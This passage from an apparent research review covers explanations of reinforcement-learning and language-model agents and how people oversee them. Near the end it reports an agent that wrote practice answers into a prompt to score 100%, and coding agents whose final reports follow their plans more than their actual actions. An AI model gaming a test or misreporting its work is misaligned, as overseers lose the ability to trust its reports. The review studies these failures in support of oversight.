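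This is a large effect, but the task was unusually favourable to the method. The researchers had trained each agent in a world that never changed, so its expectations should closely match the original kitchen. People could find the problem by comparing two pictures, so a photograph of the kitchen before the change might have helped them just as much. No group received one. The reverse model draws what usually came before an action in training, which is not necessarily the smallest change that would make the agent take that action. The study did not test whether people could use the pictures to get the agent to behave as they wanted.

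Only Gajcin and Dusparic compared two of these methods directly. The other studies used different tasks, so their scores cannot be used to rank the methods. The choice probably depends on what the user can change. The reverse world model suits someone who can move objects around the agent, while RACCER suits someone who wants to know what the agent itself could do next. COViz with reward bars seems better for judging an agent's priorities.

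None of the altered situations made people better at choosing an agent for a job. Huber and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups on this task. Gajcin and Dusparic found none between RACCER and GANterfactual-RL, and both groups scored close to chance. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. For instance, people may assume that the Pacman agent that survives longest will score the most, although an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts.

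### Why does it keep doing this?

Some patterns in an agent's behavior show up only across many decisions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that answers 10% of all requests with *The Final Countdown*. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so no single decision needs explaining, but the pattern is clearly a fault. They argue that existing methods explain single actions, single runs or whole policies, and that none lets a user point to a pattern like this and ask what causes it.

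Their proposal, BXRL, defines a behaviour as any function that takes a policy and returns a number, with higher numbers meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, they take a set of situations in which the car is close behind another and average the probability that it does not slow down:

m(π) = average of [1 − π(slow down | situation)]

If a car slows down with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three such situations, its tailgating score is 0.8. Asking why the car keeps tailgating then means asking why this score is high.

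Since the score depends only on the policy's probabilities, a program can calculate how small changes to the network would affect the score. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could use this calculation. One would find the training experiences that raised the score, another would measure how much each input contributes to it, and the third would search for the smallest change to the policy that lowers it.

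They implemented none of these three methods and ran no user study. They built a driving simulator and used it to define a collision score from six situations in which the agent's action led to a crash. Later in training, the agent learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. They reached this explanation by examining the rewards earned during training.

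Choosing the situations is likely to be the hardest part for users. A score for overtaking that only uses situations 20 metres behind another car would miss a driver who changes lanes at 10 metres. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times, and a simple average does not capture their order. BXRL offers a more precise way to ask about habits, but no evidence yet shows that people could use it to ask their own questions or would understand the answers.

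### Asking in ordinary language

Each of these systems answers one type of question, and users may not know which system they need. TalkToAgent, the 2025 system that uses a language model to split reward functions into named parts, also has a coordinator language model that reads the user's question and picks an explanation tool. One tool identifies the state variables that most affected an action, another shows the outcomes the agent expects, and others simulate a different course of action. Users can describe the alternative loosely, for example by asking what would have happened under more cautious control. For these simulations, further models write the code, repair errors and check the result. Another model then puts the result into plain language.

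The developers tested TalkToAgent on a simulated system of four connected water tanks. TalkToAgent usually matched questions to the right tool, and its repair step reduced failures in the simulations. The tests mainly checked whether TalkToAgent worked, and they provide little evidence of how much users learned from it.

The best controlled evidence on conversation comes from planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that meets stated goals rather than learning a policy from rewards. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon. The afternoon was too short to meet all 19 goals, which included cooking dinner and taking the children to a match. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the best combination.

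A conventional algorithm identified which goals conflicted and which ones a person could drop to resolve a conflict. Sixty-five people chose from a fixed list of question types and received templated answers. The other 66 could type questions freely or click on suggestions. One language model translated each of their questions into a formal query, and another turned the algorithm's result into a reply. For example, if someone asked how to find time to cook dinner, the algorithm would return the match as the goal to drop, and the reply would be that they would need to cancel the match.

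The two groups planned about equally well, averaging 20.8 out of 27 points with the language model and 20.5 with templates. People who used the language model rated the explanations significantly more helpful. They also entered half as many questions, 11.4 on average against 22.8, partly because one question could cover many goals at once.

Among users of the language model, those who asked more questions tended to score higher, but there was no such link in the template group. The answers may have helped, but it could also be that more motivated people asked more questions and planned better.

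People can still find it hard to know what to ask when they can type any question. Lay users in a pilot study struggled to come up with questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues added suggested ones. These made up 62% of the questions that people in the language-model group asked.

### Fluent but wrong answers

A conversational system can misread the question, run the wrong tool or misreport the result, and its reply may still read as well as a correct one. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. Its errors included asking for clarification needlessly and passing the question straight to the model that writes replies, without running the algorithm that should have supplied the answer. They did not measure whether the final replies were correct.

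The risk may be greater for learned policies because explanations of them often depend on approximate models of the agent, whereas in planning, a program can prove that two goals conflict. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe an earlier technique that trains a model on people's explanations of what they would do in the agent's place. The model's answers sound natural, but nothing guarantees that they match the agent's reasons.

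Suppose a user asks why the ball agent ignored the near ball, and a language model replies that the far ball is worth more. The answer is true and fits everything the user has seen, but it leaves out the discount. A follow-up question might reveal this, though only if the user suspects something is missing.

Newer language models would probably make fewer translation errors than the small 2025 model in the planning study. Designers could also make errors easier to notice by displaying the formal query beside the answer, together with the clips or numbers the answer is based on. With ASQ-IT, a user may choose the wrong settings, but the form stays on the screen and every clip shows something the agent really did. Amitai and colleagues consider adding a language model to translate free text into ASQ-IT queries, but warn that this could make the system less reliable because the menus would no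 longer restrict what people ask.

### When the agent asks

A conversation can also start from the agent's own uncertainty. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that infers its reward from human demonstrations. Someone showing it how to carry a cup of coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to a nearby laptop. The robot cannot tell from the demonstration whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show that they do.

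The researchers express the problem in a model of how people produce demonstrations:

P(path) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path) )

Each φᵢ measures one feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it while demonstrating. If βᵢ is close to 0, the demonstrations provide almost no information about θᵢ.

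The robot uses the variation between demonstrations as a clue:

1. It measures how much each feature varies. In three demonstrations, the cup's tilt might be 2, 3 and 2 degrees, while its distance from the laptop is 10, 45 and 25 centimetres.
2. It compares this variation with simulations in which a policy either pursued the feature or ignored it. A language model estimates which features people are likely to care about, so that the robot does not ask about irrelevant ones.
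3. It names the features that the person probably neglected, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.
4. The person gives more demonstrations with those features in mind.
5. The robot estimates the reward again, giving each set of demonstrations more weight on the features that the person attended to.

Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm. The targeted requests recovered the intended reward significantly better than random requests or collecting more demonstrations. People also gave more informative corrections when the robot named the features than when they had no guidance or only watched what it had learned. Watching may show a teacher that the robot passes too close to the laptop, but not whether the robot is unsure if that distance matters or has wrongly learned that it doesn't.

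The robot can only ask about features on its list, so a person with a different concern still has to notice the problem and raise it. Low variation can also mislead the robot. If the laptop sat in a far corner during every demonstration, its distance from the cup might hardly vary, and the robot could conclude that the person had taught it that feature well.

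## Whether people understand or only feel that they do

People often prefer an explanation other than the one that helps them most. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants preferred simplified text but predicted the car's behavior better with a decision tree. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, satisfaction barely differed between the displays, although some led to much better decisions. People learned most about the tank agent from the combination of displays that also slowed them down most.

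Researchers can evaluate an explanation subjectively, by asking people what they think of it, or objectively, by scoring them on a task. They disagree about how much weight each measure deserves. If people who say they understand usually do, a short questionnaire can replace a long experiment. Otherwise, a designer who relies on ratings may choose an interface that makes people confident in a mistaken understanding of the agent.

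### The case for ratings

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a scale for satisfaction, defined as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. Users rate how much they agree with statements about the explanation, for example that it has enough detail or is useful for their goals. Hoffman and colleagues argue that what counts as an explanation depends on what a person already knows and wants to do. An explanation that experts judge to be clear and precise may still not satisfy the people who have to use it.

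They also hypothesise that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models, which lead to appropriate trust and better performance. If this is right, satisfaction is an early sign of all three.

Their tests of the scale did not examine that hypothesis. They asked 35 people at a research meeting which statements were essential for measuring satisfaction. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and included irrelevant details and false statements. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scale can probably detect deliberately bad explanations, but the raters did not have to use the explanations to do anything.

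The group's later review, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), concedes that people may feel satisfied even when their understanding is patchy or wrong, and that they sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. It also warns against assuming that more trust is better. A user should know when to distrust a system, so a high trust rating for an agent that often fails is a bad result.

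The review is nearly as cautious about using performance to measure understanding. It cites an experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked, and another in which people's diagrams of a system did not reflect how well they predicted its behavior. It recommends using more than one method. For example, researchers could examine the mental models of 10 to 12 people in depth, and rely on performance scores in later studies only if the scores agree with what they found.

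*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that people's ratings of explainability are related to their performance. In the study, 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about short passages, with suggestions from a virtual assistant. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation for the suggestions and an eighth saw none. People who rated the assistant as more explainable trusted it more and performed better (p = 0.01).

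However, participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, and rated the assistant only at the end. Those who knew they had done well may have rated it highly for that reason, whether or not they understood it. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, and the assistant was not a reinforcement learning agent.

### The case for tests

Gyevnar and Towers accept that ratings of explanations show what people prefer and may help predict whether they will adopt a system. They object when researchers treat a high rating as proof that an explanation works, without testing it on the intended users for its intended purpose. Ratings may also depend on how researchers word the questions and who answers them.

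Most experiments on reinforcement learning agents are short, so their ratings mainly reflect first impressions. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose not to use the trust scale of Hoffman and colleagues because it assumes considerable experience with a system, and their participants had about 20 minutes. They also suggest that people who dislike an explanation at first might come to prefer it with practice.

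Gyevnar and Towers would judge an explanation by its "actionability", meaning its ability to affect what people do. But an explanation can also change behaviour for the worse. Silva and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to agree with a decision-making tool if it gave an explanation, even when the tool was wrong. A useful test therefore also needs a known right answer against which to check people's decisions.

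### What to test

The most common test is to have people predict the agent's next action, which researchers can check by running the agent. But people can often guess correctly when there are few options, and one action out of thousands reveals little about what an agent is trying to achieve. The test also can't be used to evaluate explanations that reveal the action, because anyone who sees that the ball agent values the far ball at 3.24 and the near one at 2 can give the right answer without understanding where the numbers come from.

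Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, describe other problems they had with this test in the tank agent experiment. Some decisions were so easy or so hard that nearly everyone gave the same answer, which hid any effect of the explanations. Participants also differed in experience and interest, and in a two-hour session they saw only a tiny part of the agent's behaviour.

Giving partial credit is also hard. Suppose the ball agent can head for the far ball (value 3.24), wait (2.92) or take the near ball (2). Judged by value, "wait" is a much better wrong answer than "take the near ball". But someone who predicts waiting may not know that the agent prefers the far ball, while someone who predicts the near ball may only have misjudged the discount.

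Goal prediction tests a broader kind of understanding. Researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, then ask people to pick an agent's goal from a list. This takes more preparation, and an explanation cannot state the goal outright. The training reward may also be a poor guide to what the agent does. Septon and colleagues' Pacman agent, for example, concentrated on normal pills although eating a ghost earned it far more.

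Between these extremes, researchers can ask about a sub-goal, such as which bridge a soldier in a game is heading for. This suits agents whose tasks take hundreds of steps. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label situations by hand. A high score might then show only that participants and researchers interpreted the scene the same way.

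In a counterfactual test, people say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For the ball agent, moving the far ball to eight steps away would be a correct answer. Researchers can check an answer by running the agent on the changed situation, but finding the smallest change that works can take a lot of computation. The test favours policies that people can work through in their heads, such as small decision trees. It is unsuitable for explanations that show altered situations, because those often contain the answer.

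Researchers can also measure how well a person and an agent perform as a team. This is closer to how people would use many agents, but a team may do well even when the person gets no explanation. Counting conflicts, such as teammates blocking each other or starting the same job, would be more specific but harder. Researchers can record response times in any of these tests, though the times are noisy and a fast answer may just be careless.

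Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that sees no explanation, to measure how much people can guess. They say a plain description of the agent's next action could serve as this baseline in some studies. They also recommend collecting ratings alongside test scores. Researchers need both measures to identify people who are confident but wrong, who may be worse off than people who never saw an explanation.

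### Four explanations of Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) applied goal prediction in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time.

| Goal | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
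| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each, choosing which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. The explanations were:

- a clip of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training
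- a forecast, in a chart and in words, of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map for that action

People also rated their confidence in each answer. After finishing with each kind of explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it made identifying the goal and how well it helped them understand the goal. Someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

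| Explanation | Correct answers | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clips | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecasts | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action text | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency maps | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the clips led to clearly better results than guessing across all four goals. With clips, 44 of the 100 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with 5 to 9 people for each of the other explanations and about 5 expected from guessing. Even with clips, people recognised the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts. They mistook the dot-eater for the ghost-eater more often than they identified it correctly.

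One easy goal accounts for most of the reward forecasts' advantage over guessing. Only "lose a life" had negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. People got it right 50.5% of the time, which is surprisingly low, and averaged about 30% on the other three goals. Someone who looked only at the sign and otherwise guessed among those three would have scored 50% overall, compared with the 34.9% that people achieved. Many participants evidently missed the clue or did not know what a negative reward meant.

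With the next-action text, people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers. Choosing it that often would have made them right about the surviving agent 36% of the time even if the text were uninformative, so their actual accuracy of 46.5% may overstate how much the text helped. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought that the agent whose goal was to die wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those the network relies on. The overall score of 22.5% is close enough to 25% that the maps may have failed to help people rather than misled them.

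### Confidence without accuracy

People often did not notice when an explanation had failed to help. Excluding answers given with the clips, they were confident or very confident in 588 of 1,200 answers, but only about 29% of those answers were correct. Of the 48 answers people were most confident about with next-action text, 20.8% were correct.

The ratings of whole explanations were not much more informative. People felt they understood the goal almost equally well with next-action text (3.50) and clips (3.56), although they were right nearly twice as often with clips. They rated the reward forecasts lowest on both questions, even though these led to the second-best score. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of ease or understanding, and concluded that researchers should not rely on these ratings to judge whether people can use an explanation.

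This conclusion is a sound warning, but the evidence against ratings is weaker than it looks. The clips had the highest ratings and the highest accuracy, so a designer who used only ratings would still have picked the best of the four explanations. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, which makes individual scores unreliable and any correlation hard to detect. And if nearly everyone is guessing, the highest scorers are mostly lucky, and we shouldn't expect ratings to identify them.

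Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the clips, which did help people. Accuracy rose from 31.2% for answers people felt unconfident about to 60.3% for those they felt very confident about (excluding five answers in the lowest confidence category). It seems that people can partly judge how well they understand when an interface helps them, but often don't notice when they have learned nothing.

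### What one game and one task can establish

The study shows that people can feel they understand an agent even when they perform no better than chance. One well-chosen case is enough to establish this, and it is a good reason not to accept ratings as the only evidence that a new explanation works.

The study is much less useful for ranking the four methods. Participants had to identify a long-term goal, which suits the clips and reward forecasts because they look ahead, while the other two methods explain only the next action. The clips and reward forecasts also came from Towers's own earlier work. The result might have been different if participants had predicted the next action instead, but the next-action text would then have given away the answer.

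It is also unclear how much the clips explained beyond what people could learn from watching the agent play, because no group watched an ordinary recording. A recording would be a fairly direct way to learn that an agent chases ghosts. The saliency maps did no better than the next-action text, which is more worrying because that text is close to the minimal baseline that Gyevnar and Towers suggest.

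Towers and colleagues list further limitations. Several participants said the survey or the explanations were confusing. The survey included no attention checks, and participants who spent longer on the questions scored somewhat higher. The agents sometimes played poorly by human standards, which may have obscured their goals. Better instructions might have raised all the scores, most obviously those for the reward forecasts.

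### How rarely researchers involve people at all

Few papers on explainable AI appear to involve people at all, whether through ratings or tests. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included some kind of human study. The count covers all of explainable AI, and most of that field deals with systems other than reinforcement learning agents.

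The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The published list of search terms leaves out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, and Suh and colleagues did not check the 18,001 papers that the terms missed. They reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would be only 7%. Smaller surveys suggest a share above 7%. One that Suh and colleagues cite found tests with users in about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. For reinforcement learning, the share in Saulières's survey was 23%, and Towers and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found user studies in 16 of 74 papers.

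Suh and colleagues' closer reading does not depend on these totals. After setting aside 16 irrelevant papers, they found that 109 of the remaining 237 had no human study, even though their titles or abstracts used terms that suggested one. Of the 128 that had one, 13 did not report the number of participants. Many of the studies only asked whether people thought the system was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Many tested students when the intended users were pilots or doctors.

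Dodge and Burnett argue for doing some evaluation without participants. An interface may generate thousands of explanations from one template, but people in an experiment see only a few. One of their templates cited similar past cases to justify predictions about whether an offender would reoffend. When they generated explanations for a whole set of test cases, some contradicted the prediction, for example by supporting "likely to reoffend" with the fact that only 25% of similar people had reoffended. A small user study could easily have missed this. But they admit that researchers lack good ways to measure how much such a flaw matters.

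### Explanations that are useful but unfaithful

Ratings and test scores don't directly measure whether an explanation is true of the agent. *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) evaluated explanations of reinforcement learning agents both with people and with checks that need no participants. In those checks, causal explanations were not always faithful to the agent. People's ratings of usefulness also depended on whether the aim was to predict the agent or to understand it, so a single question about usefulness can hide the difference. Separate ratings for the two aims still measure only how useful people think an explanation is.

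A prediction test can also miss an unfaithful explanation. People who learned the seven-step rule from the ball agent's surrogate tree would predict every choice correctly as long as the test never changed what the balls were worth. Before researchers can test people on cases where the explanation and the agent disagree, they have to find those cases by comparing the two.

### Working with an agent in real time

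Even a faithful explanation may not help people do anything better. Fernandes and Sardinha tested this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook together in a cramped kitchen. One part of their agent repeatedly chose among 12 sub-tasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and other parts carried out the chosen one. The explanations reported the current choice, so they came directly from the policy rather than from a separate model of it.

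In pilot tests, a constant stream of these reports overwhelmed people. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore limited them to moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between them. In the experiment, 14 people read the explanations on the screen, 10 heard them, and 14 received none. Everyone played four 80-second rounds.

People with explanations averaged 114.17 points and people without them averaged 125.00. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136), nor were the differences in workload or in how people rated the agent. The sample was too small to detect moderate effects, but a big benefit is unlikely, because the published test statistic implies that the true effect is probably between a loss of about 25 points and a gain of about 4.

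Scores rose by an average of 11.2 points per round with spoken explanations, 8.0 with text and 5.4 with none. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster, although these differences were not significant either. But the people who got explanations did not end up with better scores, so if they improved faster they must have started lower, and the explanations may also have distracted them at first.

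Nearly all the participants were experienced gamers, who may have been able to tell what the agent was doing by watching it. Several people in the text group did not notice the explanations until later rounds. The agent sometimes switched sub-tasks midway, so it announced one thing and then did another. People who heard the announcements tended to rate it as less trustworthy, though again the difference was not statistically significant. If that tendency is real, their lower trust would be partly justified, because the agent's announcements did not reliably predict what it did next.

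## Whether the designs carry over to long-running language-model agents

Most of the experiments described so far used small games or simulations, in which a run lasts minutes at most. Many agents people now work with are language models that write code, browse the web or do research, and they can run for hours or days, as Zhao, Sohn and colleagues note in *AgentGUI* (2026). Reinforcement learning is also part of their training, but an interface for these agents has very different material to show.

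### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict existing text, without rewards. When they later apply reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. An agent's tokens sometimes form a tool call, such as a command to run a program or open a web page. Software carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

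The rewards come mainly from two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Its score serves as the reward. For tasks that a program can check, such as fixing bugs, the agent receives a reward if its work passes the tests.

One common method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the average:

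Aᵢ = rᵢ − average(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose an agent attempts a repair four times and only the first attempt passes the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for the first attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. Training then makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. Because the reward depends only on the tests, any unnecessary steps in the first attempt also become more likely, as does any reasoning the agent wrote, whether or not it describes how the agent found the repair.

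### What changes for an interface

This method never estimates a Q-value, so an interface has no number like the ball agent's 3.24 to display. Some other methods train an extra network to estimate future reward, but the finished agent does not normally use it, and users rarely have access to it. The model gives every token a probability, but one token means little by itself. A short command is about 20 tokens long, and with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of that length. An interface could show the tank agent's four targets side by side, but it cannot show all of these strings.

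A long research task has no running score like Pacman's, and the user often has to judge how well it went. However, the agent produces text, which may include a plan, comments on its work and a final report, and the surrounding software logs each tool call.

People seem to think about these agents in familiar terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who worked with groups of language-model agents. The developers thought of these groups as teams of specialists, such as assistants and reviewers. Hilpert and colleagues' observers similarly described robots in human terms.

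### Atlas: goals, decisions and artifacts

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, designed an interface for researchers who return to a finished run they did not watch. The paper mentions reinforcement learning only in the abbreviation RLHF, which appears in an example of a research topic.

They first interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers, whose agents ran for under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had chosen and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. All 12 also often felt overwhelmed by the volume of output, and several had built their own charts or tables to make sense of it.

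These interviews led the researchers to identify three levels at which people need to understand a run. The goal level covers what the run was for. The decision level covers what the agent chose and what it set aside. The artifact level covers what the agent produced, such as papers it found, hypotheses and experiments.

Atlas shows decisions in a trajectory tree, with the research goal at the root and each node below it representing one turn of the agent's work. Branches show directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with its stated reasons. Clicking a node opens a card that describes the step, its purpose and the artifacts involved. Users can also arrange the artifacts in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph of how they relate. Links lead from an artifact back to the decision behind it.

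Fourteen researchers tested Atlas on their own research questions. Each reviewed one finished run in Atlas and another in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer, and the order varied. The runs took 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 artifacts each. The chat transcript in the standard workspace contained the same deferred and rejected directions as Atlas, so Atlas changed how easily people could find them.

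| Measure | Standard workspace (median) | Atlas (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions, out of 7 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of its artifacts, out of 7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload, out of 20 | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All three differences were statistically significant. With Atlas, 13 of the 14 people reported a lower workload, and all 14 felt more confident about what to do next. Eight people treated the deferred and rejected directions as ideas they could return to. Atlas helped less with connecting the agent's work to the research goal, and five people rated the two interfaces equally on this. Three people found it easier to stay oriented in the standard workspace.

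The study had no objective measure of whether participants identified the agent's decisions correctly or noticed its mistakes, and Suh, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any gain in accuracy or research quality. The runs that participants reviewed in Atlas also happened to be smaller, averaging 151 artifacts compared with 190 in the standard workspace, so they may have been less tiring to review.

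Six participants went on to use Atlas for about a week. All six used it to find and synthesise literature, and three also ran experiments. One experiment seemed to have succeeded according to the chat summary, but the trajectory showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Such an interface should help users catch errors like this, though this is only one case. Most of the six stayed in the chat panel and did not discover the other views of the artifacts by themselves.

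The tree also depends on what the agent writes about its own choices. The agent's instructions ask for two or three deferred options in each of two phases of the five-phase research cycle. An average run had about 16 turns, or roughly three cycles, so following the instructions would produce 12 to 18 deferred options. The average run had 22. Many of these branches may therefore be alternatives that the agent listed only because its instructions asked for them, and that played no part in its choice.

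### Agentic Path Maps: the analyses an agent did not choose

An agent can do everything a user asked and still give a misleading answer, because the request left choices open. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) give the example of a teacher who asks for the price of aquarium tickets. The agent assumes the pupils live in the state, and the teacher has to pay a surcharge on arrival. An Agentic Path Map would show the price under each assumption once the agent has finished, so the agent would not have to interrupt the teacher to ask. The paper does not mention reinforcement learning.

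The researchers tested the idea on data analysis, where different reasonable methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Each analysis has its own column in the map, and the columns are ordered by result. The rows below mark the choices behind each analysis, such as the statistical model and which variables it controls for. Clicking on a choice shows the reason for it.

The study had 48 participants who knew some statistics. Each analysed two questions, one about whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and one about fights between groups of monkeys. For one question they saw a single analysis, and for the other a map of three or nine. They stated their beliefs before and after, and the researchers calculated how far they had moved:

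weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a weight of 0.6. For people who saw a map, the displayed result was the most extreme one in the direction they moved.

People who used the map gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight, a large effect, and ended closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent 138 seconds longer and found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three had a smaller and less certain effect. Surprisingly, seeing contradictory results hardly widened the range of answers that people considered plausible.

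People rarely think of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 people named a specific different model or variable. This supports showing users alternatives instead of expecting them to ask.

The single analysis always gave the highest or lowest of the nine results, which probably exaggerates the benefit of a map, because people shown a typical analysis would have had less to gain from one. It was also reasonable for people to move towards the only result they had, since they didn't know that other results disagreed with it. The study shows that one valid result can mislead people and that a map reduces this. Human experts chose the analyses and the agent only carried them out, so the study doesn't show that agents can produce good maps.

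### Finding mistakes in a finished run

Two other studies gave people questions with right answers. Neither paper mentions reinforcement learning.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its steps in text and screenshots. They first tested three kinds of summary with 12 people. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

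The researchers then built an interface around the checklist. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant steps. Another 12 people judged eight answers each, four with the new interface and four with the original one.

Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the original, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. People caught errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident with it when they missed an error, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

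The checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface still showed a green tick. An independent check of each requirement might have worked better, but the study did not include one.

AgentGUI gave better results on an easier task. It separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and use of time into different views. Eight people answered questions about runs of 19 to 40 minutes, using AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. They were right 93% of the time with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. Both differences were significant, although one very low score with the dashboard widened the gap in accuracy.

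These questions asked people to look up facts, with hints about where to find them. In one run, the agent broke its instructions by writing the answers to practice questions into a prompt it was developing. The prompt scored 100% on those questions and 42% on new ones. The published scores do not show whether viewers noticed. The two studies suggest that better organisation helps people find what they are looking for, but may not help them recognise that an answer is wrong.

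### The agent's written reasoning as an explanation

An agent's own text seems to offer an explanation in ordinary language from the system that made the decision, which no earlier interface could do. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, and eight said they sometimes or often reviewed a model's written reasoning.

There is a reasonable argument for trusting the text a language-model agent writes more than a surrogate model. A language model reads its earlier tokens when it chooses the next one, so a plan it has written can influence what it does, whereas a decision tree fitted afterwards cannot. But the text can leave out what influenced the agent's choice. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning can diverge from the process that produced its answer.

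Their own study, which does not discuss reinforcement learning, compared what coding agents wrote with what they did. It covered 5,851 sessions from real developers, with 355,942 tool calls. On average, an agent's final report referred to only about 9% of its actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims. The omissions matter more if the report also gives the wrong impression of the actions it leaves out.

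To test this, the researchers sorted plans, actions and reports into six types of step, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured whether each report was closer to the plan or to the log of actions:

repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

C is the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan or the log, whichever it is being compared with. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads the file and edits it twice. If it reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both steps appear in the plan but only the edit appears in the log. Repair is C for the plan minus C for the log, which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

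The median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation may arise because both quantities are calculated from the same plan and log, although it remained after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report.

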